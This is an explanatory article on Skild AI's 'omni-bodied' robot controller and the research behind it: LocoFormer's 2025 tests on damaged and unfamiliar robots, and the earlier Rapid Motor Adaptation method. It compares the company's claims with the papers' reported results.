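# Deepak Pathak and Skild AI's "omni-bodied" robot brain: one model for many robots, including damaged ones

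## What Skild AI showed in 2025

Deepak Pathak is a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and the chief executive of Skild AI, which develops control software for robots. He started the company in 2023 with Abhinav Gupta, who had founded Meta's robotics lab in the same city. They want a single model, which they call "omni-bodied", that can run any robot whatever its shape. When Pathak won a young researchers' award in computer vision, Lindahl (2026) described his earlier research on AI systems that learn from images, video and their own exploration instead of human-labeled data. By then investors valued Skild at more than $14 billion.

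The company released its first substantial results in the summer and fall of 2025. It introduced its commercial model on July 29 and showed a humanoid climbing stairs on August 6. On September 24 it published videos of robots that kept moving after engineers had cut off their lower legs, locked their knees or disabled their wheels.

### Some terms

A robot's embodiment is its physical form: its limbs, joints, wheels, motors and mass distribution. A policy is the function that turns sensor readings into motor commands, typically dozens of times a second. For walking robots, the policy is now usually a neural network that engineers train by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, such as moving at the requested speed without falling. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make rewarded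 actions more likely. Nearly all of this training happens in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage and thousands of robots can train at once.

Simulators get friction, motor strength and weight slightly wrong, so a policy that depends on the simulator's exact values may fall over on a real machine. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which means varying those properties during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of them. *ZEST* (2026), a method for teaching robots athletic movements, varied floor friction and the masses of body parts, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved the simulated robot at random moments. It did this sparingly, because too much variation can make a policy overly cautious or aggressive. Skild instead randomized nearly everything, including the robot's body.

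*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) uses "zero-shot" to mean training a controller in simulation and running it on hardware without further training on real data. Skild's September claim was stronger, since the simulated training did not include the particular robots either.

In-context learning is when a model improves without changing its weights. The model's input includes its recent experience, so its output can change as that experience accumulates. Pasting a worked example into a chatbot's prompt relies on the same effect. A walking robot's "prompt" is the record of what it has just sensed and done, sometimes including an earlier trial (one attempt from a starting position until the robot falls or reaches the time limit).

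### July 29: Skild Brain

Skild AI's commercial model, Skild Brain, has two levels, according to the company's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025). A slow upper policy handles manipulation and navigation and sends instructions to a fast lower policy, which converts them into joint angles and motor torques. The August release concerned only the lower level. The September tests were also about low-level control, since the robot only had to move at a commanded speed.

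Reuters interviewed the founders. *Amazon-backed Skild AI unveils general-purpose AI model for multi-purpose robots* (Sriram, 2025) described videos of robots climbing stairs, keeping their balance after a shove and picking objects out of clutter. Skild wrote in its own post that the results it was releasing were from 2024 and that it would show newer ones over the following month.

Much of the July material is about the shortage of robot training data. Language models learned from the internet, but Pathak told Reuters that there is "no data for robotics on the internet". Collecting it with real machines is slow and expensive. Skild calculated that recording 100 trillion movements would take years even if everyone on Earth took part. It therefore pre-trains its model on large-scale simulation and on internet videos of people doing things, treating the human body as one more kind of robot,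 then trains it further on a smaller amount of real-world data. In the post, Skild harshly criticizes competitors who take an existing vision-and-language model and add less than 1% robot data. In Skild's view, such models can recognize many objects but have learned very little about physical action.

Pathak explained the choice of tasks with Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. In Skild AI's press release for the videos, Pathak summarized the paradox as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He argued that dancing and kung fu are hard for people but only require a robot to control its own body in free space, whereas climbing stairs or fitting small parts together requires vision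 and an understanding of contact.

Moravec contrasted reasoning with perception and movement, whereas Pathak contrasts two kinds of movement. Pathak's version is still reasonable, and it explains why the company films robots on stairs when the popular robot videos show backflips. He defended it again at a conference in December 2025. *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he agreed with the interviewer there that a backflip is easier to program than a climb up the stairs, where the robot must keep correcting its movements by sight.

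Skild also claims in the press release that Skild Brain is "safe around humans" because the company trained its models to apply low forces. Sriram reported instead that the model has "built-in power limits" to prevent unsafe force. A limit caps every command the robot can issue, whereas training usually just penalizes high motor effort, which makes large forces rarer but still possible. Skild's announcements don't make clear whether the company meant one or both, and they include no force measurements. Low motor force also wouldn't protect a person if a humanoid fell on them.

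### August 6: stairs by sight

A week later, Skild AI's *One Model, Any Scenario* (2025) described the lower policy in more detail. In the tests it describes, a humanoid walked through city parks and streets, climbed fire escapes and crossed an obstacle course of unstable pallets, gaps and uneven steps. A single network turned camera images and joint readings into motor commands, without mapping the terrain, planning footsteps in advance or using a separate "stair mode". A person, or the upper level of Skild Brain, supplied only the general direction.

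Skild gave few numbers, but it did report that the robot managed stairs only 3 cm deeper than its own foot, which leaves very little room for a misplaced step. The robot also carried boxes up and down stairs and corrected its footing when people pushed and pulled it. The company wrote that the model could climb endless stairs "without stumbling", but *Skild’s Brain Helps Injured Robots Learn To Limp*, an article based on a call with both founders, mentions "the occasional stumble and recovery" of the Unitree humanoid in the footage. The recovery is arguably more useful to see in a robot on a fire escape than a climb without stumbles.

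On the same call, the founders said that a robot had broken an ankle during a demonstration for important visitors and limped to the end of the course instead of falling. Gupta said that a model built for one set of hardware parameters would not have managed it. This is only an anecdote, but it led directly to the next release. After varying only the surroundings in August, Skild varied the robot's body in September.

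### September 24: the damage tests

Skild AI's post *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) and the research paper *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) both describe these tests, though they differ in places. The paper gives more of the technical detail. LocoFormer, the controller, is a policy for walking and rolling that the team trained on about 100,000 simulated robots. The same model controlled four types of real robot, all made by Unitree: the G1 and H1 humanoids, the four-legged Go2, and the Go2-W, which has wheels at the ends of its legs. None of them was in the training set.

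The team physically cut a quadruped robot's legs off at the thigh, removing the calves and four joints, one per leg. Tangermann's *New AI Can Control a Robot Even If Its Legs Get Chainsawed Off* describes a video in which this was done with a chainsaw. At first the robot stepped in place. After 7–8 seconds it began to swing its thighs through much larger arcs, which let it travel on the stumps.

That timing comes from the company's post and the paper's main text, but in a figure caption Liu and colleagues write that the robot adapted after "tens of seconds", and they don't explain the difference. The two figures may refer to different runs, or one to the first useful stride and the other to a settled gait, but that is a guess. Tangermann wrote that the robot was hobbling "almost immediately", which may just describe the early stepping in place. The safest reading is that adaptation took at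 least several seconds.

Skild also ran the same test with a specialist controller, trained for only one robot, and it flipped the robot over. This shows that the test was not trivial. The comparison would be more informative if Skild had specified how much randomization the specialist's training included, since a specialist trained with leg failures would be a stronger baseline.

**Locked knee.** Skild's post has this test under the heading "Broken legs", but nobody broke a leg. While a Go2 was walking normally, the team locked one of its knees in software. To see what that means, it helps to know how the policy moves a joint. It outputs a target angle, and a simple feedback rule, the PD controller, turns the target into torque. In its standard form the rule is

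$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*}-q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $q^{*}$ is the target angle, $q$ the measured angle, $\dot{q}$ the joint's speed, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are fixed multipliers, or gains. The team overwrote $q^{*}$ for one knee with a constant. From then on the knee held a single angle whatever the policy commanded.

The Go2 was now in effect a three-legged robot, a kind not in the training set. To stay up, it had to keep its center of mass above the triangle formed by its three working feet. It first tipped forward, then shifted its weight back, and after 2–3 seconds it could walk. The team repeated the test on a wheeled quadruped with one or two legs locked. That robot redistributed its load and kept moving, though neither account records how long this took.

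A stiff knee is a realistic fault, since joints do seize, but it is a simple one because the leg kept its full length and weight and nothing dangled or dragged.

**Disabled wheels.** The team "jammed" the wheels in software too, by setting their gains to zero while a Go2-W was rolling. The wheels stopped responding to commands, and the robot switched from rolling to stepping. When the team restored the wheels, the robot went back to rolling, which takes less energy. Liu and colleagues write only that the change was quick.

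Both accounts describe the wheels as locked or jammed, but in the formula above, zero gains mean zero torque, and a wheel without torque would ordinarily turn freely. Something else may have held the wheels, such as friction in the gearing, but the paper doesn't mention it. A seized wheel drags along the ground, while a freely turning one rolls away underfoot, so the two faults would pose different problems for a walking robot.

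The chipmaker NVIDIA, which has invested in Skild, mixes up the timings on its page *Skild AI*. NVIDIA says the robot recovers from jammed wheels in 2–3 seconds and from broken legs "after several attempts". In Skild's own account, the robot took 2–3 seconds to recover from a locked knee, and the robot that made repeated attempts had started upright on its hind legs.

**Stilts and added weight.** The team fixed stilts to a robot's legs, which made the legs longer relative to the body than any in training and raised the center of mass. The robot took a few unsteady steps, then adjusted the timing and placement of its feet and walked steadily. In another test, a robot loaded with extra mass changed its gait to keep its balance. Neither account of these tests includes the length of the stilts, the size of the load or the time the robot needed to adjust, so it's hard to judge how severe the changes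 were.

**Starting upright.** In the remaining test, the team stood a quadruped on its hind legs and switched the controller on. The hind legs had no ankle motors, and each ended in a small knob that touched the ground at a single point, so the controller had very little time to identify the robot's body before it toppled. The robot fell on the first trial. The team kept the record of that failure in the model's memory and started again. On the third trial, the robot walked on two legs and stayed up when people pushed it or added weight.

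In its post, Skild says the model "unexpectedly" treated the robot as a small humanoid and stood it on two legs. But Liu and colleagues write in the paper that they tested the Go2 and Go2-W in a bipedal mode "by activating only their rear legs". If this test used that setup, as seems likely, walking on two legs was the only option available. Either way, the improvement across trials is the clearest case of in-context learning in the release, because the model's weights were the same on the third trial as on the first and only the remembered experience had changed.

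### How far the claims reach

The company announced the September results on social media with the line "We built a robot brain that nothing can stop". The researchers were more careful on the project page for *LocoFormer* (2025), which includes a section of failure cases. They explain that with some difficult bodies the controller may not adapt fast enough to a sudden change, partly because each simulated robot kept the same body for a whole training episode, so the model was never trained on losing a leg halfway through. After such a failure the controller can start a new trial and use its memory of the fall, which is more practical in a laboratory than on a staircase.

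The accounts also omit how many times the team ran each test on a real robot and how often the robot recovered, so the videos show only that these recoveries can happen.

Skild's July and September statements about fine-tuning are compatible because they describe different things. In July, the company wrote that its omni-bodied brain "is fine-tuned and distilled to meet deployment needs" (distilling means training one network, usually a smaller one, to imitate another). This describes how Skild prepares its commercial model for a customer's work, and Sriram reported that the company fine-tunes on data from every robot that runs the model. In September, Skild wrote that everything on show came from one model "without any fine-tuning specific to a scenario", which describes a set of walking and rolling tests.

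When the company raised $1.4 billion in January 2026, The Robot Report's *Skild AI raises $1.4B to build ‘omni-bodied’ robot brain* (2026) relayed its claim that Skild Brain as a whole adapts to lost limbs, jammed wheels or an entirely new body without retraining or fine-tuning. The 2025 tests support that claim only for locomotion. Skild did not announce a comparable result for handling objects until August 2026, when its post *Introducing S1* presented a model that carries out a new task after one video demonstration. The company wrote in the same post that each new robotics task normally still takes hours of data and a fine-tuned specialist model.

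## Rapid Motor Adaptation, the 2021 method

Four years before the damage tests, Pathak helped develop Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that let a four-legged robot adjust its walk within a second when the ground or its load changed. He worked with his student Zipeng Fu at Carnegie Mellon and with Ashish Kumar and Jitendra Malik at the University of California, Berkeley. They presented the method at a robotics conference in July 2021 (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, *RMA*).

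Their robot was a Unitree A1, a fairly cheap quadruped that weighs about 12 kg and has three motors in each leg. The team used sensors that measure the angle and speed of each joint, the tilt of the body and whether each foot is touching the ground. These sensors don't measure how slippery the floor is, how much a load weighs or how strong the motors are, all of which affect how the robot should walk.

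Domain randomization alone produces the same way of walking in every condition, and it is often overcautious. Other researchers had let the robot gather data in each new place and then adjusted its policy to fit. One such method needed 4–8 minutes of data, and a robot that can't yet walk on rocks will probably fall while collecting it.

RMA instead infers the conditions by comparing the movement the policy commanded with the movement that actually happened. Meta AI's *AI now enables robots to adapt rapidly to changing real world conditions* (2021) gives the example of a leg that extends farther on soft ground, because the foot sinks in, than on hard ground. The policy needs only enough information to choose a suitable step, not the exact softness of the ground.

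### Phase one: walking with the true values

In a simulator the conditions are no mystery, because the simulator sets them. At each time step $t$ the team put 17 of them into a vector $e_t$: three numbers for the load's mass and position, twelve for the strength of the individual motors, one for friction and one for the height of the terrain underfoot. A small neural network, the encoder $\mu$, compresses these 17 numbers into eight, $z_t$, which Kumar and colleagues call the "extrinsics". The base policy $\pi$ then chooses an action:

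$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t,\, a_{t-1},\, z_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the robot's 30 sensor readings at time $t$, and $a_t$ is a set of target angles for the 12 joints, which a PD controller turns into torque.

Reinforcement learning trains the two networks together, so nobody decides in advance what the eight numbers mean. The encoder learns to preserve whatever helps the policy earn reward. This also avoids having to estimate the physical values themselves, which can be ambiguous because different causes can have the same effect. For example, weak motors and a heavy load might both make the legs sag. If the right response is the same, the policy can work without distinguishing them.

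The simulated robot earned rewards for moving forward at up to 0.35 m/s and received penalties for wasted work, hard footfalls, jerky torques and slipping feet, among other things. When the full penalties applied from the start, it learned to stay in place, because moving its joints reduced its reward. The team therefore began with very small penalties and increased them gradually.

Conditions could also change during a run. At each step, the simulator had a 0.4% chance of drawing new values, which at 100 steps per second meant a change about every 2.5 seconds. According to Yang in *New AI Strategy Enables Robots to Rapidly Adapt to Real-world Environments*, Malik said that "change is ubiquitous" and that the policy therefore assumes from the start that its environment is new. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or roughly a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

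### Phase two: estimating them from movement

A real robot has no access to $e_t$, so it can't compute $z_t$. The second phase trains a replacement for the encoder, the adaptation module $\phi$, which estimates $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of movement:

$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

This is ordinary supervised learning. The simulator still supplies the true $z_t$, and training reduces the squared error $\lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert^2$ while the base policy stays fixed.

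The team trained the module on data collected while its own estimates of $z_t$ steered the simulated robot, starting when the module was still random. They paired the resulting clumsy movements with the correct values of $z_t$, updated the module and repeated these steps. The whole process took about three hours. If they had instead recorded the base policy walking with the true $z_t$, the data would have included only competent walking. On a real robot, a bad estimate causes a stumble, the stumble produces a history unlike anything in those recordings, and the next estimate may be worse.

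Once the robot leaves the simulator, no weights change. It adapts only by continually re-estimating $\hat{z}_t$, a vector of eight numbers, so RMA resembles in-context learning with a half-second memory. Pathak told Aupperlee (2021) that "The focus is not walking. It is learning", but he was talking about the simulator, where the robot falls thousands or millions of times.

Joonho Lee's team had already trained a controller first with hidden information and then without it, in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020). As Gurram, Uttam and Ohol describe it in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), a "teacher" policy received the simulator's private information, and a "student" learned to imitate the teacher's actions from two seconds of sensor history. Kumar and colleagues named this as the most comparable earlier work, but pointed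 out that it relied on predefined foot trajectories and a separate model of the motors. RMA used neither. It also kept the original policy and trained only the estimator, so the two parts could run at different speeds.

The base policy runs 100 times a second because balance depends on quick corrections. The adaptation module runs only about 10 times a second because it has to process 50 time steps at once, which is slow on the A1's small onboard computer. The two run without a shared clock, and the policy uses the module's latest estimate. This works because friction and payload usually change much more slowly than joint angles. The team also tried a single network that took the whole history and produced actions directly, but its gait was unnatural, it performed poorly in simulation, and it could run only 10 times a second on the robot.

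### The oily sheet

To see the estimate change during a real walk, the team wrapped the A1's feet in plastic and had it walk across an oiled plastic sheet. In the run they plotted, the robot began to slip after about two seconds. Its feet were no longer moving as the same commands would have moved them on dry ground, and the module's half-second history now included this difference. Two of the eight components of $\hat{z}_t$ shifted, which changed the joint targets produced by the base policy. The robot regained roughly its original stepping rhythm, with somewhat higher knee torque.

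The two components did not return to their old values after the robot recovered. This was the desired result, since the sheet was still slippery, and it suggests that the module was tracking the surface as well as reacting to the stumble. In a similar test, the team threw a 5 kg bag onto the robot's back. The body dipped and then rose again, while two other components jumped and stayed at their new values.

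The robot crossed the oil in 90% of runs. The plot alone can't prove that the new estimate caused the recovery, but a later experiment on the two-legged robot Cassie makes it more plausible. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared an improved version of RMA with a copy that estimated the conditions only once, at the first step. In simulation, the copy fell after 7.1 seconds on average, against 14.0 for the version that kept updating its estimate. Part of that difference may be because a first-step estimate is based on almost no movement, so it is probably inaccurate as well as out of date.

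### Results in simulation

The main comparison used three separately trained policies per method and 1,000 test episodes for each. The test conditions went slightly beyond the training ranges and changed about once a second.

| Controller | How it deals with unknown conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Receives the true $z_t$ | 76.2% |
| RMA | Estimates $z_t$ from half a second of movement | 73.5% |
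| Robust | Uses one way of walking for all conditions | 62.4% |
| System identification | Estimates the 17 physical values instead of $z_t$ | 56.5% |
| RMA without adaptation | Runs the base policy without the module | 52.1% |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Tunes $z_t$ offline, using 40,000 steps of trial walking | 41.7% |

RMA came within three points of the expert, so its estimates were nearly as useful as the true values. Its 11-point lead over the robust policy is substantial, and is a fairer measure of the method's worth than its 21-point lead over RMA without adaptation. The robust policy never had $z_t$, while RMA without adaptation learned to rely on $z_t$ and then had to walk without the module that estimates it. The last row mostly reflects the test's design, because a method that needs 40,000 steps to adjust can't keep up with conditions that change every hundred steps.

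### Results on the real robot

Indoors, the team ran five trials per method in each setup, but stopped after two if a controller was failing badly. RMA crossed a foam mattress and uneven foam in every trial and stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials. Four successes in five trials is weak evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 99%.

In the payload test, the robot running RMA carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate, although training had included loads of only up to 6 kg. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot began to sag at 8 kg and eventually fell as the load grew. Without RMA's adaptation module, it rarely fell under heavy loads but hardly moved forward.

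To protect the hardware, Kumar and colleagues compared RMA on the real robot only with the manufacturer's controller and with RMA without its adaptation module. They left out the robust policy, which in simulation was the strongest of the other methods that didn't have the true values. The physical tests therefore show that this base policy needs its adaptation module, but they don't show how much better RMA would do than a good policy that never adapts.

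Outdoors, the robot walked on sand, mud and a dirt pile and through tall grass without failing. It crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80% of trials and got down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70%, although its training included no stairs. Kumar and colleagues report percentages without the number of trials, but a rate of exactly 70% requires at least ten.

### Limits

The policy used no camera images, so the robot could react to a step only after its foot had hit or missed it. Kumar and colleagues attribute some failures to sudden drops on stairs and to rocks that blocked several legs at once, and conclude that a truly reliable walking robot needs vision.

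They also tested only one body. Pathak told Aupperlee that the algorithm was "applicable to any kind of robot", which is a reasonable claim about the training method. But the trained policy had inputs and outputs for the A1's 12 joints, so it could not be transferred directly to a different robot. The method also needed changes when the researchers tried it on Cassie. The base policy had trained with perfect values of $z_t$, and the module's errors mattered more on a less stable robot. Kumar, Li and colleagues added a third phase, which trains the policy again using the module's imperfect estimates. In simulation, this raised the average time before a fall from 11.4 to 14.0 seconds, close to the 14.2 seconds of a version given the true values. These averages come from only ten episodes, each with a 20-second limit.

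Other groups have since used RMA as a baseline, and it has held up fairly well. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, built their own version and trained it in simulation on flat ground with at most 3 kg of added mass. Across five terrains and five body weights, it succeeded in 81.7% of runs, compared with 47.2% for a policy without adaptation. Its success rate was 84.6% at 2.5 times the normal body mass but fell to 36.4% at three times. When the researchers doubled the mass mid-stride, RMA initially slowed more than the other methods. One likely reason is that its half-second window still consisted mostly of movements from before the change. *CARO* and *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) both present rival methods, and the latter argues that estimating $z_t$ from history is "prone to overfitting" when the real robot behaves very differently from the simulated ones.

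The 17-number vector could describe only some kinds of damage, which is the method's most important limit for the later damage tests. Kumar and colleagues mention people who walk with sprained ankles, and in the Meta AI post they hope that robots will cope with dented feet and worn parts. But in training, motor strength varied only from 0.90 to 1.10 times its normal value. The vector had no entry for a locked joint or a missing calf, and the team tested neither.

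Liu, Zhang and colleagues used a similar two-network design on the same robot model, the A1, in *Saving the Limping* (2022), but had the simulator lock a random joint at a random moment. They then tested the controller on a real robot, using software locks and a 3D-printed clamp on the leg, and found that it could keep walking with a failed joint.

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) reports trial counts for a newer version of RMA on a real Go2. Its module estimates each joint's range of motion and the body's mass from 0.4 seconds of history. With the three joints of one front leg restricted to 30% of their normal range, the robot succeeded in eight of ten trials, compared with two of ten when the policy ran as if the robot were undamaged. At 10% of the normal range, it succeeded in three of ten, compared with none. RMA's training could not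 have prepared it to do this well, but three in ten falls well short of the "stable locomotion" with a "fully locked leg" that the abstract describes.

Half a second of movement can therefore be enough to detect a locked leg if the robot's basic design is fixed and the training includes that kind of fault. Liu and colleagues, including Pathak, nevertheless called the adaptation of RMA and similar policies "very narrow and myopic" in the LocoFormer paper. They objected that so short a history doesn't contain enough information when the policy must also work out what kind of robot it is controlling.

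## One model trained on 100,000 simulated robots

Liu and colleagues trained LocoFormer on about 100,000 simulated bodies without describing any of them to the model. The model therefore had to infer what kind of robot it was controlling, which would have been unnecessary if every robot were the same. The team presented the work at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025, where it was a finalist for best paper.

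Skild AI compares a policy trained for one robot to a student who has memorized the answers to a test. With 100,000 bodies there is too much to memorize, so training should favor a general method of detecting how the current body responds and walking accordingly. But training could instead produce one cautious gait that works only partly on every body. The policy will learn to adapt only if training rewards adaptation and the network can retain enough information to do it.

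### The bodies

The team's generator produced robots with two or four legs, with and without wheels. It followed common design principles of existing robots but didn't copy the exact measurements of any commercial robot. It varied the joints and their order along the leg, masses, centers of mass, joint limits, and motor controller gains. Liu and colleagues write that they randomized the usual physical properties "over a much wider range", but they don't list the ranges.

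Some of the real designs they later tested fall outside what the generator could produce. The Berkeley Humanoid has two slanted joints in each hip, while the generated bipeds had at most one. Unitree's G1 has joint axes offset in a way the generator had no setting for. These differences are fairly small, since a G1 is still a biped with hips, knees and ankles. "Unseen" here mostly means a new combination of familiar parts, and the tests included nothing as unfamiliar as a six-legged robot.

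Robots also differ in their number of motors, while a neural network normally has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. The team therefore made one list of joints long enough to cover most current legged robots. The policy produces a target angle for every joint on the list, and each robot uses only the angles that match its own motors. LocoFormer needs no measurements of a new robot, but somebody still has to match the robot's motors to the list. This is presumably part of the "minutes for setup" that Liu and colleagues mention on their project page.

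Pathak had tried a more elegant solution five years earlier. In *One Policy to Control Them All*, Huang, Mordatch and Pathak (2020) gave every limb its own copy of one small network. Each copy read only its own limb's sensors, controlled only that limb's motor, and exchanged messages of 32 numbers with the copies on neighboring limbs. A body with more limbs got more copies. In their largest experiment, they used 23 variants of walking, hopping and humanoid figures and held back a fifth for testing. All the figures were simulated and moved in only two dimensions, so none could fall sideways.

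In that design, the connections between the copies follow the robot's skeleton, so the engineers have to know the skeleton. LocoFormer's joint list is cruder, but nobody has to change it when a robot loses its calves. The policy has to infer the loss from how the robot responds to its commands.

### Reward over several trials

In most training for walking robots, a fall ends the attempt and the next one starts with no memory of it. LocoFormer got several trials in a row with the same body, kept its memory between them, and trained to maximize the reward from all of them together:

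$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_1 + \gamma^{H_1} G_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H_{k-1}} G_k\,\right], \qquad G_i = r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \dots$$

Here $k$ is the number of trials with one body, and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of trial $i$. $H_i$ is the total number of steps taken by the end of trial $i$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. $G_i$ is the usual objective for a single trial. Adding the trials together rewards the model for learning from a fall. An awkward step that shows the robot is front-heavy may lower the reward now but raise it in the next trial, and training can account for both effects.

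The rewards were ordinary. The simulated robot gained reward for moving and turning at the requested speed and for staying up, and lost it for bouncing, tilting, jerky motion and high torque.

In practice, the team replaced the fixed number of trials with a random time budget. The policy ran as many trials as fit in that time, then one final trial. When the budget was zero, it went straight to the final trial. The team began training with short trials and small budgets, then increased both.

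This setup comes from *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which trained a network on repeated attempts at the same problem without clearing its memory in between. (*RL²* calls the whole series a "trial" and each attempt an "episode", the reverse of LocoFormer's usage.) In one test, the network had to find a target in a maze, and both the maze and the target's position stayed the same for several attempts. The best plan was to explore on the first attempt and go straight to the target afterwards. Slow training over many mazes, rather than a programmer, builds a fast learning procedure into the network's weights, and the procedure then runs in its memory.

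Duan and colleagues also tried it on simulated slot machines with unknown odds. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the network won 83.5 times on average, compared with 82.8 for a strong strategy designed by mathematicians and about 50 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 439 times and the designed strategy won 464.

Their network received its past rewards as input, along with a signal when an attempt ended. In the LocoFormer paper, the policy depends only on past states and actions, which suits a real robot because there is no simulator to compute its rewards. The policy would have to recognize a fall from the sensor readings.

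### A memory that survives the fall

LocoFormer is a Transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. When a Transformer processes a new step, it can draw directly on any earlier step in its input. But the computation required grows with the square of the input's length, and at 50 commands a second, five seconds of walking produces 250 steps.

The team therefore used Transformer-XL, a variant developed for long texts. It divides the history into segments. While processing one segment, each layer also reads stored results from the segment before. Those results came from the layer below, which had itself read from a still earlier segment, so every additional layer extends the memory by one segment. Training doesn't go back and adjust the stored results, which saves computation. In the example that Liu and colleagues give, with six layers and segments of 128 steps, the maximum reach is

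$$6 \times 128 + 128 = 896 \text{ steps}, \qquad \frac{896}{50\ \text{Hz}} \approx 18 \text{ seconds}.$$

Most of that reach is indirect. In this example, the controller on a real robot stores results from only the last 255 steps (two segments minus one step), or about five seconds. Older information remains available only if the network has carried it forward, in condensed form, from layer to layer.

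Liu and colleagues write that they extended the context "by several orders of magnitude", which is an overstatement if this example is typical. Eighteen seconds is 36 times RMA's half second, or about one and a half orders of magnitude. More importantly, 18 seconds is long enough to include a fall and the next attempt.

Even if the memory seems short, a robot that has lost its calves for good doesn't have to remember losing them, because every later stride provides the same evidence. But later trials could push a lesson from an early trial out of memory. The team cleared the memory between episodes, when the simulator switched to another body, to avoid mixing experience from one robot with experience from the next.

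*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) had already combined Transformer-XL with memory that lasts across trials. Its agent played puzzle games in a simulated 3D world, with up to six trials per game during training. Plain recurrent networks, which compress the past into a fixed-size state, failed to adapt, and Transformer-XL did best. LocoFormer uses "trial" and "episode" in the same way as DeepMind.

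Walking is harder in one respect, because a robot that falls over ends its trial, perhaps after less than a second, and gets little experience from it. DeepMind's trials always ran their full length of 10 to 40 seconds, so the agent had plenty to learn from even when an attempt was hopeless.

### Ten robots in simulation

The main test used simulated versions of ten real robots that were not in the training set: five bipeds, three quadrupeds and two with wheels. Each robot ran in 1,000 environments with rough ground and stronger randomization. The score is the robot's average progress toward a randomly placed goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean the robot reached the goal 96% of the time.

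| Controller | What it has to work with | A1 | G1 | TRON1 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Separate training on each robot | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer, few-shot | Long memory and five seconds of practice | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer, zero-shot | Long memory | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Short-memory Transformer | Last 64 steps and the robot's geometry | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
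| GRU | LocoFormer's training, but a recurrent network | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

LocoFormer, a single policy, came within three points of the experts without practice and within one point with practice.

LocoFormer's lead over the short-memory model is weaker evidence for the value of long memory than the averages suggest, because much of it comes from one robot, TRON1. Without TRON1, the short-memory model averages 0.86 and LocoFormer 0.97, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to about 11. On the A1, the robot used for RMA, the short-memory model scored slightly higher than LocoFormer did without practice, and on the G1 it was only two points behind. For robots of a common shape, about a second of history and a description of the body seem to be nearly enough.

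The short-memory model also received the robot's geometry, while LocoFormer did not. If the geometry helped, LocoFormer's win is more impressive. But an unusual robot's geometry may have looked unlike anything in training and misled the policy. A model with short memory and no geometry would have shown whether the geometry helped or hurt, but Liu and colleagues didn't include one.

The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is the kind of recurrent network that Duan and colleagues used in 2016. It scored so low on the humanoids that forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the result. The short-memory model could recall hardly more than a second and still walked well on most of them, although it also had their geometry to work from. More likely, the GRU never learned to control this many bodies. That supports the choice of a Transformer, but it doesn't clearly show that long memory helps.

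TRON1 provides better evidence because it lets us compare LocoFormer's scores before and after practice. TRON1 is a biped without ankle joints, so it can't steady itself by pressing down with the front or back of its foot. LocoFormer scored 0.87 on it with no practice, its lowest score on any of the ten robots, and 0.96 after five seconds of practice. In the sequence that Liu and colleagues illustrate, the robot falls in the early trials and walks by the fourth. The real Go2 that learned to walk on its hind legs by the third trial had the same handicap. None of the other nine robots gained more than 0.04 from practice, mostly because they had little room to improve.

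In another test, the team randomized the properties of generated robots over ranges twice as wide as in training and measured how long they stayed up in six-second runs, with 50,000 runs per setting. All four kinds of robot survived longer when they had more time to adapt first. This shows that experience helps even on bodies more extreme than those in training, and the result doesn't depend on one odd robot.

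Liu and colleagues also examined the network's second layer while it controlled four humanoid designs. During the first second, the layer's average output was similar for all four. By five seconds, the outputs had separated into distinct clusters, one for each design. They interpret this as the network building an internal model of each body. The result fits that interpretation, but robots that move differently also send back different sensor readings, which alone could separate the clusters. A stronger test would be to replace the network's internal state for one robot with its state for another and see whether the gait changed to match.

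### What changed since RMA

Like RMA, LocoFormer uses the gap between commanded and actual movement to infer what the sensors can't measure. For example, when the team disabled the wheels, wheel commands no longer moved the robot forward, and it began to step.

The methods differ in how they learn to interpret that gap. RMA's adaptation module learned to match correct answers from the simulator, while LocoFormer learns only from the reward. The reward reflects how well the robot walked but contains no direct information about what the policy should have inferred, so if the policy misjudges the length of a leg, the only sign may be a fall a second later.

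That makes learning harder. Duan and colleagues ran into the same problem with their slot machines. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the mathematicians' strategy instead of learning from reward, it performed as well as that strategy, which showed that reinforcement learning had been the bottleneck.

In exchange, LocoFormer doesn't depend on a list of things that might go wrong, as RMA did with its 17 numbers. It can in principle respond to anything that shows up in its history, if training rewarded a similar response.

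While developing RMA, Kumar and colleagues tried and rejected a single-network approach. LocoFormer uses roughly the same approach, but with a Transformer, a much longer history, far more varied bodies and much more computation. Neither paper shows which of these changes made it work.

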